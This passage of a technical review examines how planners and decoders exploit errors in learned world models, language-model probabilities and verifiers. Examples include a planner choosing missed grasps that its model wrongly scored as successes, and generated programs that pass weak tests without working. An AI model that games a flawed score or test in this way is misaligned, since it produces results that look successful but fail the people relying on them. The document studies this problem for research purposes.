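Random guessing would pick the best plan 12.5% of the time. The model therefore did no better than chance on plans that gradient search had optimized against it, but it was useful on plans from the other two sources. Its pick from the optimized plans was still better than its pick from the recorded ones, so search had improved on past plans even though the model could not rank the results.

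Liu and colleagues used this finding to design a planner in which the proposal network suggests plans, a few gradient steps adjust them, and the world model picks one. In a test on one of their models, success was 84.0% with no gradient steps, 94.7% with two and 90.7% with twenty. The drop from two steps to twenty is six runs out of 150, which could be chance. Across three models, the five-step version succeeded 89.1% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the original gradient planner, and used 26 times less computation. Part of the gain comes from what the proposal network learned from the recorded data rather than from searching less.

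### When a wider search helps

Zhang and Li (2026) found in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* that CEM succeeded more often when it searched more. They compared a small search of 320 action sequences (5 iterations of 64) with a large one of 9,000 (30 iterations of 300). With JEPA-WM, the larger search raised the success rate of a single plan from 12.5% to 67.4% over 144 episodes of Push-T, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. Success also rose from 27.1% to 73.6% on Wall and from 61.8% to 77.1% on PointMaze. A version of DINO-WM showed similar gains.

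More search helped because most failures with the small search on Push-T were *search failures*, in which the planner never tries a good plan that its score would have preferred. In the other kind, a *scoring failure*, the score ranks a bad plan above a good one. With the small search, only 26% of episodes had any successful plan among the final 64 candidates, compared with 69% with the large search. *IMWM* (2026) gave a CEM planner with a fixed budget the true dynamics and confirmed that even a perfect model doesn't prevent search failures.

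On PointMaze, scoring failures were more common. After the small search, the final candidates included a successful plan in 90% of episodes, but the candidate with the lowest predicted cost succeeded in only 56%.

After the large search, the score was almost useless for choosing among the finalists. On Push-T, the plan with the lowest predicted cost succeeded in 66.7% of episodes, and so did a randomly chosen finalist. But the search had used the same score to raise success from 12.5% to 67.4%, so poor ranking among the finalists doesn't mean the search did harm. The zero correlation that Liu and colleagues found doesn't by itself show harm either, though in their case the true error had also stopped falling.

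Zhang and Li's results on Wall are consistent with those of Tian and colleagues. With JEPA-WM and CEM, the two studies report almost the same success after a full search, 74% and 71%. Tian and colleagues also found that, by the end, the search no longer solved 14% of the problems it had solved earlier. Zhang and Li tested only two budgets, so they might have missed a peak in success between the two. Their version of DINO-WM reached 65% on Wall after the large search, while the version Tian and colleagues tested had fallen to 39%. The two groups used different trained versions of the model, which may have had different errors.

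### One plan or many

Most robot planners carry out the first few actions of a plan, look at the result and plan again, instead of following one plan to the end. Zhang and Li tested both approaches with JEPA-WM. Each cell shows how success changed when every search grew from 320 sequences to 9,000.

| Task | One plan | Replanning |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 61.8% to 77.1% | 89.6% to 91.0% |
| Push-T | 12.5% to 67.4% | 36.1% to 68.1% |
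| Wall | 27.1% to 73.6% | 54.9% to 87.5% |

Replanning lets the robot correct a bad plan before following it too far, so it made up for most of the missing search on PointMaze. It did not do so on Push-T. When Zhang and Li gave both approaches the same total search on that task, one long search succeeded in 70 of 144 episodes and replanning in 52.

Replanning can also hide a planner's exploitation of its model. On Wall, the standard procedure for DINO-WM stops each search after 10 iterations, just before success peaks, and then replans. Tian and colleagues found that plain CEM solved 88% of problems by its second plan under this procedure, almost the same as the 89% with the round-trip check. On Cube, the check still raised success with replanning from 70% to 81%.

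In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest search that, with replanning, would do about as well as the full one. On Push-T with the INTACT model, searches of 8 and 30 iterations both succeeded in 96% of the episodes used to choose the budget. On 100 new episodes, the success rate was 94% with 8 iterations and 95% with 30. INTACT starts its search from actions suggested by a trained network, so even a short search begins near a good plan.

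Across 16 combinations of model and task, the reduced searches averaged 30% of the full budget. In 14 combinations, success on new episodes was at most 2 percentage points lower than with the full search. One exception was Push-T with a model called Fast-LeWM, where success fell from 95% to 89%. LeWM on Reacher needed 24 of 30 iterations to match the full search, even though Tian and colleagues found that single plans for this model and task often got worse during the search. Replanning may explain the difference, since the robot runs only the start of each plan before searching again.

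In one case, a short search did much better than a long one. INTACT succeeded on Reacher in 100% of new episodes with one search iteration and in 85% with all 30. Fifteen failures in 100 episodes are unlikely to be due to chance, and the longer search probably moved away from suggestions that were already good enough. Replanning doesn't always repair the damage from a longer search.

*When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026), by an independent researcher, gives a small example of this. Chen let a planner act on Push-T until a set point, then varied the amount of search for the next decision only. The robot went on to succeed in 9 of 16 cases with 4 updates to the plan, 8 with 8 updates and 7 with 12. Both extra failures came from the same starting scene, so the counts are weak evidence of how often more search hurts. In that scene, one of the models predicted a cost of 19.7 for the 4-update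 plan and 10.3 for the 12-update plan, but only the 4-update plan led to success.

The best amount of search therefore depends on the model, the task, the type of search and how often the robot replans. Tian and colleagues suggest measuring a planner's adversarial rate on about 50 problems before using it, and Li and colleagues compare each search budget with the full search on up to 100 episodes. Both methods require running the plans, which is easy in a simulator. Without an accurate simulator, developers would have to run the plans on a real robot, including the ones that fail.

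## Whether more accurate world models make more search safe

The robot experiments described so far kept the world model fixed and varied the search, but other experiments vary the model. Making a model less accurate on purpose produces failures that more search can't fix, and retraining a model on a planner's own mistakes removes some of those failures. But in one study, a predictor 81 times larger didn't let a planner aim any farther ahead, and even with a perfect simulator, planning failed more than half the time when the target was far away.

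### Accurate predictions and good choices

Developers usually train a world model to predict recorded events as closely as possible, then give it to a planner. Two papers complicated the expectation, held by many researchers around 2018, that better predictions would produce better control. Janner and colleagues, in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), kept the model's imagined sequences of states short because each predicted state is the input to the next prediction, so errors build up. Lambert and colleagues, in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), pointed out that training a model to predict well doesn't train it to rank actions well.

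Suppose one plan is worth 60 points and another 50. Model A rates them at 40 and 30, so it is wrong by 20 points on each but ranks the better plan higher. Model B rates them at 54 and 55. Its average error is only 5.5 points, but it ranks the worse plan higher.

Model A's error does no harm because it raises or lowers both ratings equally. A lower prediction error therefore doesn't guarantee better choices. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried dozens of plans for each task in a simulated kitchen. For a typical task, 64% of the squared error in the predicted final states was common to all the plans. Removing that shared error would make the model much more accurate, but the improvement alone wouldn't show whether the model had become better at ranking plans.

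Larger world models have achieved better results on many tasks. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2024) reports that performance rose with model size, up to an agent with 317 million parameters that handled 80 tasks. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft by practising inside a world model trained on recordings. These results show that large models can be useful, but whole-system scores alone don't show whether exploitation shrank. That requires measuring how far the predicted value of the chosen actions exceeded their true value.

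The two systems also search differently from the robot planners discussed earlier. Sommer and Schilling note in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) that the Dreamer programs use the world model to train a policy but don't plan with it when they act. TD-MPC2 does plan, but it learns its internal representation together with the score it uses to choose plans. The planners below measure distance to a goal in a representation learned for general use.

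### The known-solution probe

Jia and colleagues use a *known-solution probe* to tell search failures from scoring failures. For a task with a known working plan, they calculate that plan's predicted cost with the planner's own world model. If that cost is lower than the predicted cost of every plan the planner tried, they label the failure a search failure. Otherwise, they label it a scoring failure.

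Most of their tasks came from short stretches of recorded demonstrations. The goal was the stretch's final state, so the recorded actions were a known solution. On Wall, they wrote a route through the door by hand. They also used Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening doors, and RoboCasa, the simulated kitchen. All the planners used CEM. The table shows how many of all failures were search failures.

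| Environment | DINO-WM | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 29 of 34 | 23 of 28 (JEPA-WM) |
| Wall | 19 of 25 | not tested |
| Metaworld | 0 of 67 | 0 of 85 (JEPA-WM) |
| RoboCasa | 0 of 15 | 0 of 10 (V-JEPA-2-AC) |

In one Metaworld door-opening task, DINO-WM predicted that CEM's plan would open the door, with a cost of 0.79. The door stopped partway, and the true cost was 1.67. The recorded solution opened the door fully, for a true cost of zero, but DINO-WM had predicted a cost of 1.00 for it.

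The planner's failures came from the predictions, not from how it measured distance to the goal. Jia and colleagues tested how well this distance, the planner's cost, separated successful plans from failed ones on Metaworld. The cost scored 0.94 out of 1 when computed from the images the robot actually reached, but 0.54, little better than a random guess, when computed from DINO-WM's predictions of those images. When one plan for a task succeeded and another failed, the successful plan had the lower true cost 98% of the time but the lower predicted cost only 25% of the time, which is worse than chance. CEM had selected many of the failed plans for their low predicted cost.

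A longer search won't necessarily fix a search failure. On the Wall task, Jia and colleagues recorded only the final candidates, so CEM may have evaluated a plan earlier in the search with a lower predicted cost than the scripted route. Tian and colleagues had found that DINO-WM succeeded less often on the same task as CEM ran longer.

### Four times more search

If the candidates are fixed in advance and the errors are independent and light-tailed, regret grows at most with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. But CEM chooses new candidates according to the model's errors, so Jia and colleagues treated this limit as a prediction to test. They quadrupled the number of plans per iteration and measured how the predicted and true costs of the chosen plan changed. The table shows the correlation between these two changes, which is close to 1 if true cost falls most where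 predicted cost does and close to 0 if the changes are unrelated.

| Environment and model | Correlation of the changes | Successes with normal search | Successes with four times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, DINO-WM | 0.51 | 62 of 96 | 70 of 96 |
| Push-T, JEPA-WM | 0.24 | 68 of 96 | 70 of 96 |
| Metaworld, DINO-WM | −0.10 | 45 of 112 | 43 of 112 |
| Metaworld, JEPA-WM | −0.02 | 27 of 112 | 34 of 112 |

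On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks with each model. The median true cost rose slightly with DINO-WM, from 0.628 to 0.667, and stayed at 0.664 with JEPA-WM. On Push-T with DINO-WM, the median true cost fell from 0.170 to 0.126. The difference between the two environments is clear for DINO-WM but could be due to chance for JEPA-WM. The rise from 27 to 34 successes could also be due to chance.

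Searching less didn't help avoid exploitation either. On 28 other Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues cut the number of plans per iteration from 300 to 60 and then to 30. Successes with DINO-WM fell from 13 to 9 and stayed there, and every failure was still a scoring failure. Even a search of 450 plans in total found one with a lower predicted cost than the known solution.

The effect of more search also depended on how accurate the model was for the task. For each of 168 new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues took 30 recorded action sequences that began and ended in similar positions. In 95% of tasks, at least one of the 30 would have succeeded. DINO-WM picked a successful sequence in 50% of tasks, barely more than the 45% expected from a random pick. Applying the same cost function to the real outcomes would have picked a successful one in 80%.

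When DINO-WM could choose from more of the 30 sequences, its success rate rose from 47% to 63% in the tasks where it ranked sequences most accurately and fell from 42% to 32% in those where it ranked them least accurately. The tasks were split this way after the results were known, and grouping them by ranking quality partly guarantees this pattern. Still, the same increase in choice helped or hurt depending on the model's accuracy.

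Averaging the 30 sequences and running the result, with no world model, solved 127 of the 168 tasks. The sequences DINO-WM picked solved 84, and those JEPA-WM picked solved 87. Without information about where the robot's hand should end up, the averaging method solved only 13.

### Making the model worse

Metaworld and Push-T differ in many ways besides the accuracy of their models. To isolate accuracy, Jia and colleagues kept the Push-T tasks and planner the same and degraded only the predictor, by storing its parameters with fewer bits. They ran the probe on 32 tasks at each level of precision. They also tested a version of CEM on 96 new episodes, with 100 recorded action sequences among its first 300 plans.

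| Precision of the predictor | Scoring failures among all failures, DINO-WM / JEPA-WM | Successes out of 96, DINO-WM / JEPA-WM |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 22% / 33% | 86 / 85 |
| 6 bits | 80% / 0% | 57 / 85 |
| 5 bits | 90% / 38% | 44 / 86 |
| 4 bits | 91% / 73% | 6 / 67 |
| 3 bits | 100% / 100% | 0 / 1 |

Scoring failures became DINO-WM's main type of failure as soon as its precision was reduced. At full precision, CEM failed 9 of the 32 probe tasks, and 2 of those were scoring failures. At 6 bits it failed 15, and 12 were scoring failures. JEPA-WM tolerated reduced precision until 4 bits. At 3 bits, planning with either model did worse than averaging recorded sequences without a model, which solved 53 of the 96 episodes.

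As precision rises from the bottom of the table to the top, the planner succeeds more often, and a larger share of its remaining failures are ones that better search might fix. This supports the view that better predictors solve the problem.

The test has three limitations. The search budget stayed at 9,000 plans, so the test doesn't show whether a larger search would have brought the scoring failures back. Rounding a model's parameters may also cause different errors than training it on too little data. And the best predictor tested was an existing model at its normal precision, so the results don't cover more accurate models.

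Moving the goal farther away can undo some of the benefit. When Jia and colleagues doubled the distance to the goal on 32 Push-T tasks, 13 of 25 failures with the undamaged DINO-WM were scoring failures, compared with 3 of 20 at the original distance. With JEPA-WM, 18 of 19 failures were still search failures.

### Making the model better

Jia and colleagues also tried to improve the two RoboCasa predictors by training them further on some of the 14 available demonstrations, then tested them on tasks from other demonstrations. CEM went from solving 75 of 90 tasks to solving 82 with DINO-WM, and from 80 to 84 with the billion-parameter V-JEPA-2-AC. A robot that stood still would have solved 69 of the tasks, so these gains are larger than they look.

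Only one of DINO-WM's 8 remaining failures was a search failure, and none of V-JEPA-2-AC's 6 was. Retraining therefore made exploitation rarer, but it didn't change the type of failure in the way the Push-T table would suggest.

Tests on old plans had looked more promising. Before retraining, CEM had found a plan with a lower predicted cost than the known solution in each of 24 development tasks. After retraining, DINO-WM predicted a lower cost for the known solution than for any of those old plans in 15 of the 24. But when CEM searched the retrained model on the test tasks, it found new plans that the model overrated. Testing an improved predictor on plans that exploited its predecessor's errors can therefore make it look safer than it is.

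Changing the score gave a similar result. The new score compared the change a plan was predicted to cause with the change needed to reach the goal. With DINO-WM, it ranked a successful recorded sequence above a failed one 77% of the time, up from 55%. But when CEM used the new score to search for plans, successes went from 75 to 74 with DINO-WM and stayed at 80 with V-JEPA-2-AC.

### What a perfect simulator can't fix

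Some planning failures would occur even with perfect predictions. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) measured how far ahead a target can be before a world model stops giving useful guidance. At points along successful Metaworld demonstrations, they compared the expert's next five steps with 100 random alternatives. They used the model to predict where each five-step sequence would lead, then scored the sequence by how close that was to the target. They define the *plannable range* as the farthest tested target for which, on average, at most 10% of the random alternatives scored better than the expert's actions.

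The researchers' most consistent model gave useful guidance over a range of ten steps, while the tasks took between 16 and 53. Enlarging the predictor about 81 times, from 3.75 million to 305.5 million parameters, improved its predictions but left the range at ten. The next distance tested was twenty steps, where the larger predictor still didn't provide useful guidance, so the test could have missed a modest gain. The researchers compared sizes only with five-step rollouts, and they added training data at the first increase in size, so the test didn't fully isolate the effect of size.

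They then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts every outcome exactly. The planner succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps ahead. When the target was twenty steps ahead but the planner still imagined only five, it succeeded in 41%. Using the learned model, it succeeded in 40% of episodes at that distance.

The failure comes from scoring a plan by how close it gets to the target. Suppose a robot is one metre from its goal, but a wall is in the way and the only door is three metres to the side. A planner that looks one metre ahead compares walking up to the wall with walking towards the door. A perfect simulator predicts that walking to the wall ends closer to the goal, so the planner goes there and stays. The planner hasn't overrated any plan, so optimism is zero, but regret is large. More search can't help, because the planner already prefers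 the wrong plan. On three tasks that the learned model always failed, Alrasheed and colleagues gave the planner ten times as many candidates, and it still failed all 60 episodes.

Looking farther ahead helps, even though the model's errors have more steps to build up. On eight tasks with targets twenty steps ahead, Alrasheed and colleagues extended the rollout from five steps to twenty. In one version, they examined fewer plans to keep total computation the same.

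| Predictions from | Five steps | Twenty steps, same computation | Twenty steps, four times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 16.9% | 29.4% | 36.9% |
| Perfect simulator | 3.8% | 46.3% | 55.0% |

With the short rollout, perfect predictions did worse than learned ones. Once the rollout could reach the target, they did much better. The comparison isn't exact, because the simulator measured distance between true positions and the learned model measured distance in its own representation. But it suggests that accuracy helps only when the score rewards the right plans.

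Sommer and Schilling prove that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a suitable score. Suppose a model describes each state by two numbers and scores plans by how far from the goal they end. One plan ends 1 unit away in the first number, and another ends 1 unit away in the second. If the developer multiplies the first number by ten everywhere and adjusts the predictor to match, every prediction remains exact, but the first plan appears ten times as far from the goal as the second. Multiplying the second number instead reverses the order, so two models that both predict perfectly can rank the same plans differently.

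One remedy is to train a separate network to estimate how many steps remain to the goal and use that estimate as the score. In TwoRoom, with goals 100 steps away, Sommer and Schilling found that this raised CEM's success from 13% to 73% with LeWM. It made little difference with another model, PLDM, and on Reacher it lowered success with LeWM from 99% to 88%. The learned score is also a predictor, so a planner can exploit its errors too.

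Another remedy is to search only among plausible plans. Alrasheed and colleagues had a trained robot policy propose eight action sequences at each step and used the world model to choose one. The success rate rose from 65% to 77% across 16 tasks. On the seven tasks with room for improvement, choosing with the perfect simulator instead would have added only about 6 points, a difference that could be due to chance. When the search is this narrow, the world model's remaining errors seem to reduce success only slightly.

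### Retraining on the planner's own failures

Sommer and Schilling built a planner called RP1, a neural network that revises a plan eight times using the plan's predicted score and the gradient of that score. It examines 9 imagined outcomes per decision, compared with CEM's 9,000. It isn't a weak optimizer, though, because most of its search against the world model happens in training, before the robot acts. Training can involve up to about 25 million such revisions, all scored by that same model.

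RP1 learned to exploit the world model, LeWM. On Cube, LeWM sometimes predicted that the cube would attach to the arm after a missed grasp, so RP1 chose grasps that missed.

Sommer and Schilling responded with *Dyna*, a method from 1991 that alternates between acting and improving the model. They ran RP1's plans in the simulator, collected 3,600 episodes, and trained the world model on an equal mix of these and the original demonstrations. They then retrained RP1 against the corrected model. The second figure in each cell below is the success rate rescaled so that a robot that does nothing, which succeeds 56% of the time, scores zero.

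| World model | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 92.7% / 83.4 | 95.0% / 88.6 |
| PLDM | 85.3% / 66.6 | 93.3% / 84.8 |

With PLDM, two rounds of retraining removed more than half of the failures. On the episodes used to choose between rounds, success was 83.3% after one round and 90.3% after two. With LeWM, a second round didn't help, and the reported result comes from the first.

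The planner's failures are useful training data because they contain the situations that the model gets wrong and the planner seeks out. Suppose a certain missed grasp occurs in one of every 10,000 ordinary episodes, but in half of the episodes where the planner exploits the error. Collecting 1,000 examples would take ten million ordinary episodes but 2,000 of the planner's. A larger model trained on the original recordings would have almost no examples of the missed grasp to learn from, however well it predicted everything else.

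Sommer and Schilling didn't test whether 3,600 more ordinary episodes would have helped as much. In Tian and colleagues' comparison on Wall, corrected data worked better than more training on the original labels, but the error there was a mistake in the data rather than a gap in its coverage.

In both rounds, the planner could find new errors in the corrected model. Missed grasps became much rarer with LeWM, but Sommer and Schilling report that retraining reduces exploitation without eliminating it, and that nobody yet knows how to predict when exploitation will return.

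## Language models searched for their highest-scoring output

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, so a program can search for the most probable one, just as a robot's planner searches for the highest-scoring plan. Researchers in machine translation tried this in the 2010s and found that wider searches produced worse translations. Two of them searched exhaustively and found that the most probable translation was often an empty text. Developers now usually sample many answers and use a trained scoring model to choose among them, which works much better but also has limits.

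### How beam search works

A language model writes one token at a time, giving each possible next token a probability based on the text so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens and the probability of stopping at the end. If the model gives "Birds" a probability of 0.5, "sing" after "Birds" 0.2, and stopping after "Birds sing" 0.1, the text "Birds sing" has a probability of 0.01.

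There are too many possible texts to score them all, so *beam search* keeps a fixed number of partial texts, called the beam size. At each step it extends every partial text with every possible token and keeps only the most probable results. It stops when the most probable text it holds is complete. The beam size is the search budget, and a beam of 1 takes the most probable token each time.

In older, non-neural translation systems, wider beams typically gave better translations, with diminishing returns. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that this was no longer true of neural systems. They tested eight language pairs, and in almost every case quality fell once the beam passed a certain size, which ranged from 4 (Czech to English) to about 30 (English to Romanian). Quality fell mainly because wider beams found shorter translations, which have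 an advantage because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Adjusting the scores for length moved the best beam size to between 30 and 50 in most cases, but quality still fell beyond that.

In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, Murray and Chiang (2018) widened the beam of a Russian-to-English system from 10 to 1,000. The system lost more than 20 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one, and 37.3% of its translations were empty. Adding a tuned bonus for each word recovered 22 points. With the bonus, a beam of 1,000 scored slightly higher than a beam of 10 without it, but slightly lower than the best beam size with the bonus.

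### Searching every translation

Beam search can miss the most probable text even with a beam of 1,000. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed a search that is certain to find it. Adding a token always lowers a text's probability, so the search can discard any partial translation that is already less probable than some complete one. For each of 2,169 English sentences translated into German, they started from the best translation that beam search had found, then explored every partial translation that could still lead to a more probable one.

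| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Returned an empty translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam of 1 | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Beam search translated well only because it usually failed to find what it was looking for. Even a beam of 100 missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of sentences. (The known-solution probe for robot planners borrows from this way of separating search errors from model errors.)

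Long sentences were affected most, and the most probable translation was empty for almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens. Forbidding very short translations didn't solve the problem, because exact search then tended to return translations about a third to half as long as the original sentence. But on about half of the test sentences, Stahlberg and Byrne fixed the length at that of the beam search translation, and exact search then did no worse than beam search, with both scoring 37.0 BLEU. Fixing the length at that of the human translation raised exact search's score to 37.9.

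### Many good texts and one bad one

An empty text can be a model's highest-scoring output even if the model almost never produces it. Suppose a good translation of a sentence has 20 words, with two equally good choices for each word, which makes 2²⁰, or about a million, good translations. If the model divides 99.9% of the probability equally among them and gives the empty text the other 0.1%, a random draw will be a good translation 99.9% of the time. But each good translation has a probability of only about one in a million, so the empty text is about a thousand times more probable than any of them.

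In this example, widening the beam from 512 to 513 changes the output from a good translation to the empty text. After nine words there are 512 good partial translations, each with a probability of about 0.2%. They fill a beam of 512, so the search drops the empty text, but a beam of 513 keeps it. At the tenth word the good partial translations split again, and each one's probability falls just below 0.1%. The empty text is then the most probable option in the wider beam, so the search stops and returns it.

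If a better model gives the empty text a probability of only 0.01%, beams of up to 8,192 are safe, so a tenfold better model allows a search sixteen times wider. Exact search would still return the empty text unless its probability were below about one in a million. For a 40-word sentence, the threshold is about one in a trillion, because the accuracy required grows exponentially with the length of the text.

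### A faulty model or the wrong target

Stahlberg and Byrne attributed the error to the model, since a good translation model should give a low score to an empty translation, which leaves out the whole meaning. Stahlberg's later review, *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), described using a narrow beam to hide this error as "fighting fire with fire".

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel argued in *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) that the same thing can happen with a perfect model. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and a small fraction of training examples contain one of ten bad texts instead. A model that learned these frequencies exactly would give a bad text the highest probability unless that fraction was below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one example in a trillion was bad, random sampling would almost never produce a bad text, but an exact search for the most probable text would always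 return one.

The perfect model predicts exactly how often each text occurs. Treating that frequency as a measure of quality is a mistake that greater accuracy can't correct, though cleaner training data might. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) studied systems that sometimes copied the original sentence instead of translating it, as some of their training examples did. Copies made up 2.6% of English-to-French outputs with a beam of 1 and 3.5% with a beam of 20. When the researchers added copies to 10% of another system's training data, its accuracy fell by more than half at every beam size except 1, but on the clean portion of the data, wider beams improved the translations.

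The most probable output can also be unlike anything the model normally produces. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, which is about 11 million times more probable than any particular sequence with 60 heads. But so many sequences have about 60 heads that in practice nobody will ever see all heads. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains text generation in the same way. A random draw almost always comes from the *typical set*, the texts whose average probability per token is close to what the language's unpredictability suggests. The most probable text usually lies outside that set and tends to be flat and repetitive.

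The most probable text is sometimes better than a random sample. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a model trained on 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A randomly sampled story has ten misspellings on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. (They give the chance of no misspellings as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance that every word is misspelled.) Yet the most probable story has no misspellings, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. Searching for the most probable text removes mistakes that vary but favours a mistake that always takes the same form.

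### Whether larger models lose the defect

Yoshida and colleagues ran exact searches for the highest-scoring outputs of models with up to 7 billion parameters. For a small Chinese-to-English translation model, the highest-scoring output was empty for 57.7% of sentences. For LLaMA-7B, a general language model more than 20 times larger, it was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. The tasks differ, so these figures don't show that size made the problem worse, but the larger model clearly still had it.

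Further training helped more. Alpaca and Guanaco are versions of LLaMA-7B trained further on examples that always include a full answer, and their most probable answer was empty for 16% and 7.7% of the same instructions, respectively. Both had other faults, though, and Guanaco's most probable answer was often a piece of the instruction. The instructions that still led to empty answers were generally open-ended, while most of those that LLaMA answered properly were factual questions with a single answer. This fits the calculation above, in which the problem arises because probability is divided among many good texts.

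Good texts often scored just below the bad text that scored highest. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the translation model rated the empty text about five times more probable than "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." When Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable translation of a given length, up to 12 tokens, the results were nearly always fluent as long as the length allowed a full sentence. Changing what the search maximized fixed much of the problem without changing the model.

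*Salute the Classic* (2024), which trained Llama 2 models to translate, concludes that the beam search problem may no longer apply to large language models. Ordinary beams may be safe with these models, but perhaps only because they are too narrow to find the bad text.

*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) tested whether answers that a model rates more probable are more often correct. It compared eight ways of generating text on six benchmarks, using Qwen and Olmo models with up to 8 billion parameters. Across the questions in a benchmark, more probable answers were usually correct more often. But among 32 answers to the same question, the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero on every benchmark except MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Easy questions probably explain the correlation across questions, since they tend to get answers that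 are both probable and correct.

The correlation across questions is of little use to a search, which has to choose among answers to the same question. Settings that produced more probable answers did not reliably produce more correct ones. There was some sign that better models help, because the correlation across questions was stronger where a model was more accurate.

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) are more optimistic about a milder kind of search. They raise the probability of each complete text to a power above 1, rescale the results, and sample from the new distribution. This favours tokens that lead to a few very probable continuations over tokens that lead to many improbable ones, a preference they call valuable for reasoning. The method is still risky when there are many good answers. In the example with a million translations, squaring the probabilities raises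 the chance of drawing the empty text from 0.1% to 51%. Problems with only a few good solutions avoid this risk, which may be why methods of this kind did best on MATH500 in Zenn and Geiping's tests.

### Letting a trained judge choose

A *verifier* judges whether an answer is correct. It may be a learned model or a fixed procedure such as a set of software tests. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained one on grade-school mathematics, had a language model write many solutions to each problem, and kept the solution the verifier ranked highest. This raised accuracy substantially, and according to *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), the gain matched that from a model 30 times larger. But accuracy began to fall after several hundred solutions per problem.

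Dalal and colleagues tested how the quality of the judge affects how much search is useful. They used beam search over whole steps of reasoning, in which a beam of 4 compares 16 candidate steps at a time. The judge was either the language model's own probability for the text or a *process reward model*, a network trained to estimate whether each step is correct. The table gives accuracy on 5,975 questions in ten subjects with the trained judge, and the change in accuracy with each judge.

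| Language model | Trained judge, beam of 1 to beam of 4 | Change with trained judge | Change with model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 42.3% to 51.2% | +8.9 points | −3.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.2% to 65.4% | +6.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% to 75.1% | +3.4 points | about 0 |

The same search therefore helped with the trained judge but had no effect or did harm with the other. The experiments went no wider than a beam of 4 because a single run on one subject took about a week on one high-end chip. The results therefore don't show at what width the trained judge would begin to fail.

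They also derived a formula for the largest useful number of candidates,

n ≈ 1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²),

where Δ is the difference in true quality between a correct step and a wrong one, and σ is the standard deviation of the judge's errors. When Δ is 2.33 times σ, the limit is 16 candidates. Halving the errors raises it to about 52,000. This looks like strong support for the view that better predictors outpace search, but the formula assumes Gaussian errors and exactly one correct candidate, however many there are. If a fixed share of the candidates were correct, the same errors would impose no limit at all, and more search would keep helping. Dalal and colleagues describe their limit as a cautious one for this reason.

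### The limit set by false positives

Some verifiers only accept or reject answers, so a program can keep sampling until the verifier accepts one. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are correct, and the verifier passes every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it passes 100 correct ones and 9 wrong ones, so the first accepted answer is correct 100 times out of 109, or 91.7% of the time. More sampling makes the program more likely to find an answer the verifier accepts, but doesn't make that answer more likely to be correct. If the verifier passed only 0.1% of wrong answers, the first accepted answer would be correct 99.1% of the time.

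The limit is much lower for hard questions. If only one answer in 1,000 is correct, the first accepted answer is correct 9% of the time with the original verifier and 50% with the better one. Suppose half of the questions are easy, with 10% of answers correct, and half are hard, with 0.1% correct. Each cell gives the share of questions answered correctly, then the share answered incorrectly. The program leaves the rest unanswered.

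| Samples allowed per question | Verifier passes 1% of wrong answers | Verifier passes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% / 8% | 33% / 1% |
| 100 | 49% / 35% | 54% / 5% |
| 1,000 | 50% / 50% | 71% / 22% |

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the program with the first verifier should stop after about 23 samples. By then it has solved most of the easy questions, and most of the answers it would accept later are wrong. With the better verifier, extra samples on the hard questions do about as much good as harm.

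Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming tasks. The verifier was the set of tests that came with each task, and a much larger hidden set showed which accepted programs worked. One accepted program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests did not expose the error because they contained only whole numbers.

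Weaker models wrote more of these false positives. Several weaker models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, however many attempts they made. The share of false positives also rose with the number of attempts, because the tasks that remained unsolved were the hard ones. If a faulty program did four times as much harm as a working one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that test. When faulty programs did little harm, some models could benefit from many more attempts.

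*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar gap in mathematics. Automatic grading accepted some solutions that people rejected after reading them. The gap persisted at every number of samples tested and was wider on harder problems.

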